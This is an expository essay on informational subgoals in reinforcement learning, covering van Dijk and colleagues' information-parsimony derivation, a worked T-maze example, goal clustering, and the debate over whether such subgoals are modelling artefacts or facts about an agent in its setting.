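# How far subgoals derived from information measures depend on the assumed goals, state encoding and costs

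## What an informational subgoal is and what goes into computing one

An informational subgoal is a state at which an agent pursuing a larger goal has to start using information about that goal that it has not used before. For example, someone visiting an office in a tall building needs only the floor number while in the lift, but needs the room number once the doors open. This change makes the corridor outside the lift a natural place to divide the journey in two.

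The idea of an informational subgoal comes from artificial life, a field that studies living systems through minimal computer models. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) started from the hypothesis that organisms use no more information than their performance requires, since gathering and processing it takes energy. From this assumed informational pressure, they derived a definition of subgoals that does not mention doors, corridors or any other feature of a map. Computing a subgoal this way requires a model of the world, a list of possible goals with their probabilities, and a penalty for using information. A researcher has to choose all of these, so the resulting subgoals may reflect those choices rather than the agent and its world.

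### Worlds, goals and doorways

The usual model of an agent making decisions over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot on a floor plan divided into squares, the states might be the squares and the actions the four compass moves. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn a policy that collects a lot of reward.

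An MDP has a single reward function and so describes a single task. To describe an agent with many tasks, van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, uses a family of MDPs that share the same states, actions and transitions and differ only in their rewards. A goal g, which occurs with probability p(g), selects the reward function, and the policy becomes π(a|s,g) because the right action depends on the goal as well as the state. In most examples a goal is a square to reach, but formally it is an index on reward functions, so it could also be something to avoid. The utility U(s,g,a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s under goal g and following the policy from then on.

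Machine learning researchers widely use the same construction. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal-conditioned MDP with eight components, including two probability distributions that a single-task MDP often leaves out, one over starting states and one over goals.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives the agent larger units of behaviour than single actions. The standard unit is the option, which consists of a policy, a rule for where it may begin and a rule for when it ends. A subgoal defines what an option is meant to achieve. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe in which the designer picks a state, gives the option an internal reward for reaching it, and ends the option there. A higher-level policy then chooses among the options. The choice of subgoal states matters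 because well-chosen options help an agent explore and reuse skills across tasks, while a poorly matched set can slow its learning.

Doorways are the standard example of a subgoal. If one door joins two rooms, every path between the rooms crosses it, so an agent that knows how to reach the door has solved part of every task that ends on the other side. Such a place is called a bottleneck state, and Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, call the doorway its "canonical example". *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) still describes doorways as natural subgoals. To score a state, Şimşek and Barto take every pair of a starting state and a destination, find the fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through the state, and add up the fractions with a weight for each pair. States that score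 higher than their neighbours are the subgoals. In their two-room grid, these are the squares on either side of the doorway, which score slightly higher than the doorway itself. The weights can reflect a probability distribution over reward functions, so assumptions about goals enter even a definition that looks purely geometric.

*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) defines subgoals as states where the agent has to consider new information about the goal before it can choose its next action, instead of picking states by their position in the graph of possible moves. The method finds these states by keeping that graph fixed and varying the goal, then automatically builds options from them.

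### Counting information in bits

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely cards has 2 bits, and an outcome known in advance has 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

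Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a further quantity Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Knowing Z can reduce the information that X and Y share, but it can also increase it. If X and Y are the results of tossing two fair coins and Z records whether they differ, neither result helps predict the other, so I(X;Y) = 0. Once Z is known, each result determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Similarly, knowing that the goal is the kitchen is little help in deciding whether to turn left or right without also knowing the current position. The quantity of interest is therefore I(G;A|S), the information that the goal G carries about the action A given the state S. Van Dijk observes that it is generally larger than I(G;A).

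### Relevant goal information

The mutual information I(G;A|S) is a difference of entropies, H(A|S) − H(A|S,G). The agent uses goal information at a state to the extent that its action there is hard to predict without the goal and easy to predict with it. This quantity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so an agent with four moves uses at most 2 bits per action, however many goals it has.

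Different policies can perform equally well and still use different amounts. Suppose that one possible goal lies due north and another to the north-east. A first step north is a good move for both, whereas a first step east is good only for the second. An agent that always starts by going north needs no goal information for that step, and an agent that goes east whenever it can has used some for no gain. Relevant goal information is accordingly a minimum over policies. Van Dijk and colleagues obtain it by solving

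min over π(a|s,g) of [ I(G;A|S) − β E[U(S,G,A)] ]

where E[U] is the expected utility. The number β is the trade-off weight. When it is small, information is expensive and the agent puts up with poor results to save bits. As β grows without limit, the agent performs as well as possible and economises only among the policies that tie for best.

The solution follows from ordinary calculus. Let p(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g), summed over goals, be the agent's average policy, the odds of each action at s for an onlooker who does not know the goal. Then

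I(G;A|S) = Σ p(s,g) π(a|s,g) log [ π(a|s,g) / p(a|s) ]

Now hold the utilities and the distribution over states fixed, and raise one probability π(a|s,g) slightly. The objective changes at the rate

p(s,g) [ log ( π(a|s,g) / p(a|s) ) − β U(s,g,a) ]

The average policy shifts too, but the terms this produces cancel. (The logarithms here are natural ones; a change of base only rescales β.) For each state and goal the action probabilities must add up to one, so at the minimum this rate need not be zero, but it must be the same for every action the agent uses. Hence log (π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)) equals β U(s,g,a) plus a constant that does not depend on the action, and

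π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) exp( β U(s,g,a) ) / Z(s,g)

with Z(s,g) making the probabilities sum to one. Van Dijk's thesis prints this formula with a minus sign in front of β, which would make the agent prefer its worst actions. His own derivative, set to zero, gives the plus sign, and his earlier formula for a single task has it.

Under this formula, the agent starts from its average behavior in a state and departs from it only as far as the current goal makes worthwhile. When β is near zero, the goal has almost no influence on what the agent does.

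Both sides of the equation contain the policy, because the average policy and the utilities depend on it. One therefore solves it by repetition, adapting a loop that van Dijk gives for single tasks:

1. Fix β, γ, the goal distribution and a distribution over states. Start from a policy that picks all actions with equal probability and set every utility to zero.
2. Average the policy over goals to get p(a|s).
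3. Recompute π(a|s,g) from the formula, using the current utilities.
4. Update each utility to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected utility of the next state and action.
5. Return to step 2 until neither the policy nor the utilities change by more than a small tolerance.

Van Dijk had no proof that the loop always converges, but he found that it converges well in practice. For perfect performance he set β to a million, because the computer cannot handle the exponentials when β is much larger.

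### New goal information

Relevant goal information is a total for each decision. It can stay high over a whole stretch of the journey while the agent keeps using the same fact, such as which room the goal is in. To find the places where a new fact comes into play, van Dijk and colleagues subtract what earlier choices have already used:

I(G;Aₜ | past, sₜ) = H(G | past, sₜ) − H(G | past, sₜ, Aₜ)

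Here Aₜ is the action at time t and sₜ is the state in which the agent takes it. Equivalently, suppose an onlooker knows the policy and tries to guess the goal. The onlooker starts from the goal distribution and, after each move, multiplies the probability of every goal by π(a|s,g), the chance of that move under that goal, then rescales. New goal information at a state is the average amount by which the next move reduces the onlooker's uncertainty about the goal. Van Dijk estimates it this way, by sampling many journeys.

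Definitions of the past vary. The 2010 paper conditions on earlier actions and the present state, and averages over sequences of up to five steps. The thesis conditions on all earlier states and actions. It also adds I(G;past | Aₜ, sₜ), which measures goal information that mattered earlier and that the agent can now drop.

Van Dijk and colleagues then define a subgoal as the point where a "significant qualitative change of the task at hand occurs", meaning that the agent's actions start to depend on a part of the goal that had not guided them before. In their six-room grid, the largest transitions fall at doorways and corners. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so someone has to decide how far a state must stand out to count as a subgoal.

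### A junction worked by hand

A T-shaped maze is the smallest case that shows all of this. A stem of three squares leads north to a junction, where one arm of two squares runs west and another runs east. The goal is equally likely to be the end square of either arm. The agent starts at the foot of the stem and performs perfectly, which is the limit of very large β.

In the stem, the right move is north whichever goal is current. The action is certain even without knowing the goal, so H(A|s) = 0 and the agent needs 0 bits of information about the goal. At the junction, the agent goes west for one goal and east for the other. Without the goal, the two actions are equally likely, so H(A|s) = 1. With the goal, the action is certain, so H(A|s,G) = 0 and the agent needs 1 bit. The policy formula gives the same result, because the average policy at the junction is half west and half east, and multiplying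 it by exp(βU) with a large β makes the probability of the wrong turn almost zero.

All of that bit is new, because the three moves north are equally likely under both goals and so reveal nothing about the goal to an onlooker. One square into the west arm, the agent must go west again, but its turn at the junction has already revealed the goal, so the new goal information is 0. The junction is the only informational subgoal in the maze.

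That result depends on where journeys begin. Suppose the maze, the goals and their odds stay the same, but the researcher places the agent on any of the six non-goal squares with equal probability, regardless of the current goal. Half of the agents in each arm now have to turn round. The right action there depends on the goal, so choosing it takes 1 bit of information about the goal, as it does at the junction. Averaged over the six squares, the agent uses half a bit per decision. An agent that always starts at the foot makes five decisions on each journey and uses 1 bit in all, or a fifth of a bit per decision.

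### Grouping goals

A related calculation sorts the goals instead of the states. If an agent can store only a rough version of its goal, some distinctions are more worth keeping than others, and goal clustering looks for the classes that preserve most of what matters for action. The tool is the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing one quantity while keeping what it reveals about another. Let C be the class to which a goal belongs. Van Dijk minimises

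I(G;C) − β′ I(C;A|S)

over all ways of assigning goals to classes, with the number of classes fixed in advance. The weight β′ plays the same part as β but is a separate choice. The solution is

p(c|g) ∝ p(c) exp( −β′ Σ p(s) D(s,g,c) )

where the sum runs over states and D(s,g,c) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities for goal g at state s differ from the average for class c. (The thesis omits the factor −β′ at this point, and the derivation puts it back.) Two goals end up together when the agent acts alike for both in most states. The repeated updates can settle on a second-best answer, so van Dijk runs them from several random starting points.

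Goals should be clustered by the similarity of the actions they require, for which similarity of value is a poor substitute. In a minimal example from Hyeon and colleagues, an agent on a line has one goal a step to its left and another a step to its right. Both are equally near and therefore equally valuable, but they require opposite moves, so an agent that remembers only the distance cannot act correctly. Hyeon and colleagues measure what a compressed goal Z leaves out as I(A;G|S,Z). When each goal belongs to exactly one class, replacing Z with the class C gives the part of the agent's goal information that the clustering discards.

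Suppose each arm of the maze ends in a second fork with two goals, giving four equally likely goals and 2 bits of goal entropy, and the goals are to be clustered into two classes. Grouping the goals by arm keeps the bit that the agent needs at the first junction and loses the one it needs at the second fork. Pairing each western goal with an eastern one does the reverse. If every journey starts at the foot of the stem, the agent passes the first junction once and a second fork once, so the two groupings tie. If the agent may instead be on any square whatever its goal, grouping by arm is better. It keeps 1 bit at the first junction, while the other grouping keeps 0. At each second fork, where the agent uses 1.5 bits, it keeps 1 bit compared with half a bit. The division of the maze into west and east therefore depends on both the layout and an assumption about where the agent tends to be.

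### What the modeller supplies

None of these quantities can be computed from a map alone. The calculation needs the following inputs:

- The set of goals and the goal distribution p(g). These determine the average policy, against which the formula measures every departure. In both the 2010 paper and the thesis, the goals are the open squares of a grid, all equally likely.
- The states, or more exactly the state encoding, which is the choice of what counts as one state and how finely to divide them. Since I(G;A|S) takes the state as given, whatever the modeller writes into the state is something that the agent knows free of charge.
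- The actions. Their number sets the ceiling on goal information, and their effects decide where the best moves for two goals part ways. The modeller also settles the action labelling, that is, which moves in different states count as the same action.
- The distribution over states. It can follow from a starting point and a policy, or the modeller can impose it. Van Dijk makes it uniform in his basic algorithm, on the assumption that the agent has no prior knowledge of which states are more likely.
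- The costs. These include the price of information, through β, and also the rewards and the discount factor. Van Dijk and colleagues pay the agent 1 for reaching the goal, with γ at 0.9, while the thesis charges it 1 for every step except the one that enters the goal. Such prices can create structure of their own. In one of Şimşek and Barto's grids a move from a dark square costs a hundred times as much as a move from a light one, and their measure finds two doorway-like subgoals that do not come from the way the squares connect.

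## The case that informational economy is enough to produce subgoals

Van Dijk and colleagues accept that a researcher must specify a world, a set of actions and a list of goals before calculating anything. But they argue that the researcher need not also define what makes a good subgoal. An agent that uses as little information as its performance allows will, they argue, organise its behaviour around certain states, which they take to be its subgoals.

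### Why using information should cost anything

Van Dijk and colleagues start from the energy that animals use to process information. The retina of a resting blowfly uses about 10% of the animal's energy, and the human brain uses about 20% of the body's. They reason that an animal that processed only the information it needed would have more energy left for surviving and reproducing, and so would outcompete wasteful rivals. They also expect evolution to remove capacity that is no longer used, as happened to the eyes of some cave fish. They call these assumptions the information parsimony hypothesis.

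Measurements from flies support the premise. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, the first explicit estimate of energy use per bit came from blowflies, which use around 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for each bit of visual information. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded from the light-sensitive cells of four fly species and found that both energy use and information rate rose with the brightness of the light. About a fifth of a cell's maximum energy use was fixed and continued even in darkness. Maintaining unused capacity therefore takes substantial energy, as the hypothesis requires. But the energy used per bit falls as the cell transmits more bits, whereas the subgoal calculation penalizes every bit equally.

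These figures are for vision. Van Dijk and colleagues expect that keeping a goal in mind uses energy too, since it is also a kind of information processing, but this is an inference. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review of the physics of neural computation, lends it some support. The review describes information processing in neural circuits as energetically demanding in general, and is critical of most computational models of neurons for assuming that it uses no energy.

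Van Dijk answers two objections to the premise. The first is that the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who had predicted that brains would strip redundancy out of their signals, later gave the idea up, partly because the higher levels of the brain have far more neurons than the lower ones. Van Dijk replies that his hypothesis concerns information that is irrelevant to the task. If a brain represents the relevant information many times over, each bit it takes in requires more resources, which increases the pressure to leave out the rest. The second objection is that some senses work close to the limits of physics. Single cells in a toad's retina respond to one photon, which suggests that evolution favors accuracy regardless of the resources required. Van Dijk replies that many animals have lost senses or abilities, such as moths that can no longer hear.

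### The complaint about designed subgoals

By 2010, researchers had many ways to find subgoals automatically. Some counted how often an agent visited a state, some divided the graph of possible moves into regions, and others looked for states that led to unfamiliar territory. Van Dijk and colleagues object that each method rests on a different "designer imposed" assumption about how to structure a task. The designer decides what a subgoal looks like in some domain and then engineers a way to find matches. Van Dijk and colleagues include Şimşek and Barto's shortest-path measure among these methods.

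The usual defence of such subgoals was that agents learned faster with them. Van Dijk and colleagues do not dispute this, but they note that hardly anyone had compared the methods with one another. Van Dijk later added a difficulty in principle. A hierarchy is supposed to help with future tasks, but the agent cannot know which hierarchy will help until it learns what those tasks are.

Informational cost offers a reason for hierarchy even when an agent has nothing left to learn. A year before the subgoal paper, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv studied in *Hierarchical Behaviours* how a layered architecture changes the amount of information that an optimally acting agent must process. They argued that this amount helps explain the benefit of layered behaviour.

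### How little goal information the agent needs

The simulations use simple floor plans. In the 2010 version, the agent moves north, east, south or west on a grid of six rooms, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. Van Dijk's thesis keeps these moves but takes its main floor plan from Şimşek and Barto. In both versions, every open square is equally likely to be the goal.

On that floor plan, naming the goal takes 9.4 bits, which corresponds to roughly 675 possible squares. Van Dijk found that an agent performing perfectly needs only 1.06 bits of goal information per choice on average. A choice among four moves can use at most 2 bits, so some gap was inevitable, but the agent needs only about half that maximum. It can hold most of its goal in long-term storage and load a small part at a time into a working memory.

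Imperfect performance is cheaper still. In the 2010 grid, van Dijk and colleagues varied the trade-off weight β and recorded how much utility the agent obtained for its bits. With half of the goal information that the best policy requires, it still achieved close to 90% of the maximum. The first fraction of a bit buys most of the performance, so an agent that pays for information has good reason to stop short of perfection. (Both results charge only for information about the goal. Charging for information about the agent's position as well gives a different set of trade-offs.)

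### Preferred paths

A grid usually offers many equally short routes between two squares. Van Dijk compared the parsimonious agent with one that chooses at random among the best moves. Both perform perfectly, but the parsimonious agent tends to travel through squares in line with a doorway. On a map of where it spends its time, these squares form a lattice of preferred paths.

The reason is how the agent breaks ties. Suppose again that two goals are equally likely, one due north and the other to the north-east. An agent that tosses a coin between equally good moves always goes north for the first goal and goes north half the time for the second. Its average policy is three-quarters north, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 bits comes from the coin toss and the remaining 0.31 bits is information about the goal. An agent that always goes north first avoids using those 0.31 bits. Across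 hundreds of goals, the same economy favours moves that suit as many goals as possible, so the agent repeats the same routes. Van Dijk calls this "ritualised behaviour".

Van Dijk and colleagues describe the result as two strategies, neither of which was built into the agent. The first is least commitment, in which each move rules out as few goals as possible. If the goal changed on the way, the agent's earlier moves would then be more likely to suit the new goal too. To an onlooker, the same behaviour resembles concealment, because mutual information is symmetric, so an action that depends little on the goal also reveals little about it.

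Delay can be a bad idea. A driver who waits until the last moment to steer into a corner, for example, may crash. Van Dijk and colleagues respond by assuming that the reward function already accounts for such risks, which would make the late turn suboptimal, so the agent would not choose it. This makes whoever writes the rewards responsible for anticipating the danger.

### Doorways and crossing points

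The agent needs more information about the goal in the middle of the floor plan, where the goal may lie in any direction, than near the outer walls. It often needs less in a doorway than in the squares around it, since only two moves are useful there. Van Dijk and colleagues found local peaks in the information needed in front of doorways, sometimes several squares away, and especially at what they call crossing points, where the agent has to commit to one doorway or another. The agent tends to travel from one peak to the next.

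A change in the task is easier to identify from new goal information than from the total, which can be high without such a change. Van Dijk and colleagues compare two squares where the agent needs almost the same amount of goal information. Much more of it is new at the square in front of a doorway, while at the other the agent is mostly still using information it needed on earlier steps.

The doorway result arises because the agent needs different information on each side of the door. While crossing a room to reach the next one, it needs to know only that the goal is elsewhere and which door leads there. Once through the door, it needs to know where the goal is in the new room, and it can drop the earlier information from working memory.

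Van Dijk mapped how much new goal information the agent must load at each square of a six-room world, and how much old goal information it can discard. Both amounts are high around doorways, but at crossing points only the new information peaks. He concludes that doorways and crossing points are two types of natural subgoal. At a doorway the agent exchanges one part of its goal for another, whereas at a crossing point it mostly adds to what it already holds. The junction of the T-shaped maze is a pure case of a crossing point, because the agent loads 1 bit there and has nothing to discard.

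Crossing points are the best evidence that the informational definition does more than rediscover doorways. A crossing point may be an ordinary square in the middle of a room, and there is no particular reason to expect methods that search for bottleneck states to pick it out. However, the maps do favour doorways in one respect, because Van Dijk multiplies each value by the probability of finding the agent on that square, which raises the scores of busy squares. Doorways also stand out in the 2010 map, which shows the amount of new information on arriving in a square.

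*InfoBot* (2019), which trains agents while limiting how much goal information their policies use, later took up the distinction. It credits van Dijk and Polani with first connecting such information to the structure of decision-making, and argues that "decision states" are a more economical and accurate guide to good subgoals than bottleneck states. In the T-shaped maze, for example, every square between the foot of the stem and the ends of the arms is a bottleneck, since removing it would split the maze, but the agent makes a decision only at the junction.

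In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani build options from these states, which they argue can be interpreted as subgoals "for the current task class". The claim covers a family of tasks in one environment, not every possible task there.

### Regions that match the rooms

Goal clustering approaches the same structure from the other direction, by looking for regions instead of the boundaries between them. In van Dijk's six-room world, every goal falls wholly into one class, neighbouring goals go together, and the borders between classes tend to lie at doorways. With six classes, the grouping matches the rooms especially well. (A second grouping, which van Dijk computes for a different purpose, ignores the walls.)

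To choose the number of classes, van Dijk divides the goal information that the classes capture by the most that they could hold:

I(G;C) / log₂ |C|

where |C| is the number of classes. Four classes could hold 2 bits, for example. He tried from two to ten classes, and in the symmetric worlds with four, six and nine rooms the ratio was highest when the number of classes equalled the number of rooms. He suggests that these most efficient groupings are natural abstractions of the environment.

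This is weaker evidence than it first appears. When each goal belongs to exactly one class, I(G;C) equals the entropy of the classes, and the ratio measures how evenly they divide the goals. Six equal rooms with one class each score 1, the maximum, and merging two rooms into one class lowers the score to 0.97. The ratio is therefore high for one class per room whenever the rooms are the same size, and also for three classes of two rooms each, where van Dijk finds a secondary peak. In an asymmetric six-room world, the best number of classes is seven. The position of the borders is stronger evidence than the number of classes, because the borders come from the similarity of the agent's actions and don't depend on the ratio.

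### What "sufficient" and "solely" mean

The 2010 paper ends with the claim that information parsimony "is sufficient for the treatment of emergence of sub-goals". Van Dijk and colleagues base this on the fact that their method does not depend on any domain, architecture or implementation, which they say frees them from the assumptions behind the engineered methods. Van Dijk goes further in the thesis, where he stresses that the preferred paths, transition points and abstractions "arise solely as direct results from considering informationally bounded cognition", and says that minimising information "is enough to give rise to the sought after concepts".

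In context, these claims are about which pressures lead an agent to develop subgoals. Other explanations hold that subgoals help the agent learn faster or cope with a complicated world. Van Dijk designed his scenarios so that none of the structures would improve the agent's performance. Pressure to economise on information can explain the preferred paths, but performance cannot, because the agent that breaks ties at random does just as well without them.

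The case is less clear for the subgoals themselves. In the T-shaped maze, each goal has only one optimal route from the foot of the stem, so an agent indifferent to saving information would behave the same way. The junction would still stand out to anyone who measured new goal information. Parsimony explains why an agent would put off using that information until it had to, and why it would care about the amount, but the goals and the layout force the choice at the junction.

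Van Dijk says his results do not settle which hierarchy is best, how many subgoals it should have, or whether the abstractions fit together into levels.

### Why the result might be general

The argument for generality is partly mathematical, because Shannon's measures apply to any system with inputs and outputs, whatever its mechanism, and a goal in this framework can be any reward function. Goal information is lowest when the policy for each goal is close to the average policy, so van Dijk expects preferred paths wherever an agent has several equally good ways to act, even where there are no rooms. He also expects transitions at states that connect separate, densely connected regions, whether or not those regions are rooms.

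He also finds that the same pressure produces other kinds of structure. In one experiment, an agent can reach its goal by two routes of equal length, each using two actions equally often. On one route the correct action alternates at every step, and on the other at every second step. An agent without memory takes each route half the time. Van Dijk then gives the agent a two-state memory, which it does not need to perform well, and has it take future informational costs into account. It now chooses the first route 78% of the time, and the sensory information it needs falls from 0.875 to 0.7 bits per step. With four memory states, it also learns the other route's pattern and needs only 0.23 bits per step. The experiment assigns no cost to memory, though van Dijk acknowledges that a real memory would probably have one.

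The case is harder to make in continuous space, where an agent that can move in any direction usually has a single shortest path to its goal. Without several equally short paths, parsimony no longer produces preferred ones. Specifying the one perfect direction would also take infinitely many bits. Van Dijk answers that organisms rarely need to be perfect. If any direction close to the best one is acceptable, the agent again has a range of good choices and a finite amount of information to economize on.

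Van Dijk's most general argument, which does not depend on any simulation, is that an agent whose processing is limited or uses up resources must exploit whatever regularities let it act well with less processing. He believes that these regularities can come only from the environment, the agent's goals and its embodiment, meaning the body through which it senses and acts. If he is right, any limited agent should develop some organisation of this kind, but changing its goals or available actions could change which states it is organised around.

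## Two rival readings: modelling artefacts, or facts about an agent in its setting

If changing the goals or actions can change the subgoals, they can be interpreted in two ways. On the artefact reading, informational subgoals are by-products of the modeller's choices, and attributing them to the agent is a mistake. On the relational reading, they are real, but only relative to an agent and its setting. In the same way, a ledge can be within reach for a cat and out of reach for a tortoise, and this is a fact about the animals and the ledge that doesn't depend on an observer.

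### The artefact reading

The simplest argument for the artefact reading uses an agent whose goal is fixed and known. Knowing the goal can't make this agent's actions more predictable, so H(A|S) equals H(A|S,G) and I(G;A|S) is 0 in every state. A six-room world with one fixed destination still has all its doorways, and the agent still has to walk through them, but none of them is an informational subgoal. The subgoals also disappear if the modeller includes the goal in the state, because the measure then no longer counts information about the goal as additional to the state.

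When there are several goals, the modeller's choice of goal distribution limits how much information about the goal a journey can provide. If the starting square does not depend on the goal, the new goal information at each step, given all earlier states and actions, adds up to at most H(G), an onlooker's uncertainty about the goal before the first move. Two equally likely goals therefore provide at most 1 bit over the whole journey, however large the world is.

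The modeller can also control where the information falls. Suppose an agent in an empty rectangular room performs perfectly using the four compass moves. The modeller chooses any square that is not against the west or east wall, and places the goal on the square just west or just east of it, with equal probability. On every other square except the two possible goals, at least one move lies on a shortest path to both, so the agent needs no goal information. On the chosen square it needs 1 bit, as at the junction of the T-shaped maze. The room itself doesn't single out that square, so the modeller could have put the subgoal almost anywhere.

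*Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) contains a less contrived example. An agent starts at a random square in the left of two rooms and has one of four tasks, each with its own end square. The option that helps most with planning ends just beyond the hallway. Ending it in the hallway would only add a decision, since all four tasks continue with the same step to the right. One square later, no single move suits all four. The example is about faster planning, but choosing the endpoint by goal information would give the same result, because the agent needs no information about its goal in the hallway but needs some at the next square. With a different set of tasks, the hallway could be the better place to stop.

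### The ugly duckling theorem

This argument has a general precedent in the study of similarity. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved, in his ugly duckling theorem, that any two distinguishable things share as many properties as any other two, if every possible property is counted. So if similarity means the number of shared properties, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

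Blumson presents the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* as a count of properties. Suppose there are n complete descriptions, exactly one of which fits any given thing. Each property corresponds to a set of these descriptions, so there are 2ⁿ properties. Two things with different descriptions share a property when its set contains both descriptions. Each of the other n − 2 descriptions can be in the set or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² shared properties. Each thing also has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks. Any two such things therefore share a third of the properties that at least one of them has.

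Shortening the list of properties does not avoid this result. Blumson shows that the proportion stays at a third if we leave out properties that nothing has, and falls to zero for every pair if we keep only the complete descriptions. He concludes that properties need to be weighted by how natural or important they are. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treats the theorem and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle as examples of a relativity that comes from logic and language. "Grue" is an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

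Weighting all goals equally leads to a similar tie. In van Dijk's framework a goal can be any reward function, so suppose each goal assigns one of the four moves to every square and gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it makes the assigned move. A world with n squares has 4ⁿ such goals. If they are all equally likely, a perfect agent needs 2 bits of goal information in every square, whether or not the square is a doorway. The layout makes no difference unless some goals have more weight than others.

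The parallel is limited, however. Van Dijk's uniform distribution already contains weights, since it gives all the probability to goals of reaching a particular square and none to any other reward function. Given those weights, the walls and the available moves determine where the information falls, without further choices by the modeller. The theorem shows that weights are necessary but leaves open whether they are arbitrary. It is hard to say what would make one property more natural than another, but someone could count how often an agent has a particular goal.

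### Goals assigned from outside

No author appears to have made this objection to informational subgoals in full. The closest general statement is in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, where Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) ask when information is meaningful to a physical system. They criticise theories that begin by assigning the system a goal, such as maximising a utility function, and argue that the information in such theories "has meaning for the external scientist who imputes goals to the system". They cite an early paper on relevance by Polani and colleagues as one example. Their criticism is about meaning, but it also applies to relevant goal information, which likewise depends on a utility function that the modeller assigns.

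Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful only if a system needs it to stay in existence. For example, if a researcher moved birds that hide food to random places, their memories of where the food is would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die. By contrast, swapping rocks between fields would hardly affect how many crumbled within a year. So no scientist has to assign survival as a goal. But an agent whose only goal is survival has one certain goal rather than a distribution of goals, and therefore no informational subgoals. To derive any, a modeller would have to divide survival into needs such as food and water and specify how often each arises.

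Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) address subgoals more directly in *IR-VIC*. They object that *InfoBot* and the earlier work of van Dijk and Polani rely on external goals. Their agent discovers subgoals without external goals or rewards. It learns a set of options that each lead reliably to a different place, with a penalty on the information it uses about which option it is following. The subgoals are the states where it still needs a lot of this information.

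This method removes external goals but still depends on the modeller's choices. Modhe and colleagues make every option equally likely, fix each option's length at 30 steps and supply coordinates to the network that identifies options from where they end. They also choose how heavily to penalise information. When the penalty was high, the agent sometimes learned no options, and the information fell to zero in every state. They chose the final penalty because it worked best on validation tasks that had goals. They accept that such choices are inherent in learning without supervision.

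### The relational reading

A defender of the relational reading can accept all these calculations. A real agent has a body that can make only some movements, lives in a particular place and faces some tasks more often than others. These measurable facts determine at least some of the inputs. An agent in the empty room that really has only those two goals has good reason to treat the square between them as special, because that is where it must know which goal it is pursuing.

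Van Dijk's closing argument supports this reading, because it traces an agent's organisation to its environment, goals and embodiment. The argument is compatible with his sufficiency claim if informational pressure brings out structure already present in the agent's situation. But it is a substantial concession, because the pressure then produces no subgoals without suitable goals and surroundings.

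The relational reading also requires the agent to have goals. Van Dijk considers whether a goal might be just a "high level human modelling tool", but cites studies that found neural correlates of goals in humans and monkeys. He also argues that any organism that can switch between coherent patterns of behaviour must have some internal representation that regulates them, and he applies this argument even to a nematode worm. There was a similar dispute over whether animals organise their decisions in hierarchies or whether people project this onto them. Van Dijk cites evidence of hierarchical organisation in leeches, crickets and the human prefrontal cortex. He also assumes a uniform distribution over goals, which none of this evidence supports.

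Modhe and colleagues describe informational subgoals as tied to what an agent can know and do, whereas bottleneck states depend on how the environment is connected. Their results give some evidence that these subgoals are more than artefacts. They discovered subgoals in a two-room world, then rewarded a new agent for visiting similar states in worlds with six larger rooms. It reached its goal 92.9% of the time, compared with 85.9% for an agent rewarded for visiting hand-picked corners and doorways. The gap is only about two standard errors, and both kinds of world consist of rooms joined by doors. Still, subgoals that merely reflected the modelling choices in one world would be unlikely to help in another.

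Psychologists take a similar view of human behaviour in resource-rational analysis. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, derive behaviour from people's goals, the structure of their environment and the limits of their minds, assuming that people make the best use of what they have. They want independent evidence about those limits because infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. They also report that some apparent errors in reasoning make sense once researchers recognise that people's goals differ from those the experimenter intended. This treats people's goals as facts that an experimenter can get wrong. Lieder and Griffiths also advise redoing the analysis if exhaustion or brain development changes a person's limits enough.

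Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, apply this approach to subgoals and test it on people. They assume that an agent uses one set of subgoals Z for all its tasks in an environment, and score the set by

V(Z) = Σ p(s₀,g) V(s₀,g;Z)

where p(s₀,g) is the probability of having to get from s₀ to g, and V(s₀,g;Z) is the value of the best plan using those subgoals, after subtracting the steps taken and the time spent planning. The best set depends on the environment, the distribution of tasks and the method of planning.

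Their framework also weakens the argument from a single certain goal, because such a goal rules out subgoals based on goal information but not those based on other costs. In one example, an agent's only task is to cross a grid. A subgoal halfway across reduces the work of breadth-first search, which examines squares in order of their distance from the start, but increases the work of a random walk, which would often reach the goal without passing through the midpoint. *A space of goals* gives a similar example from mountaineering. In poor visibility, walkers sometimes aim deliberately to one side of their destination, and such interim goals can reduce the information they need along the route. In clear weather they could head straight there, so whether they need the subgoal depends on what they can see.

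### A test for the inputs

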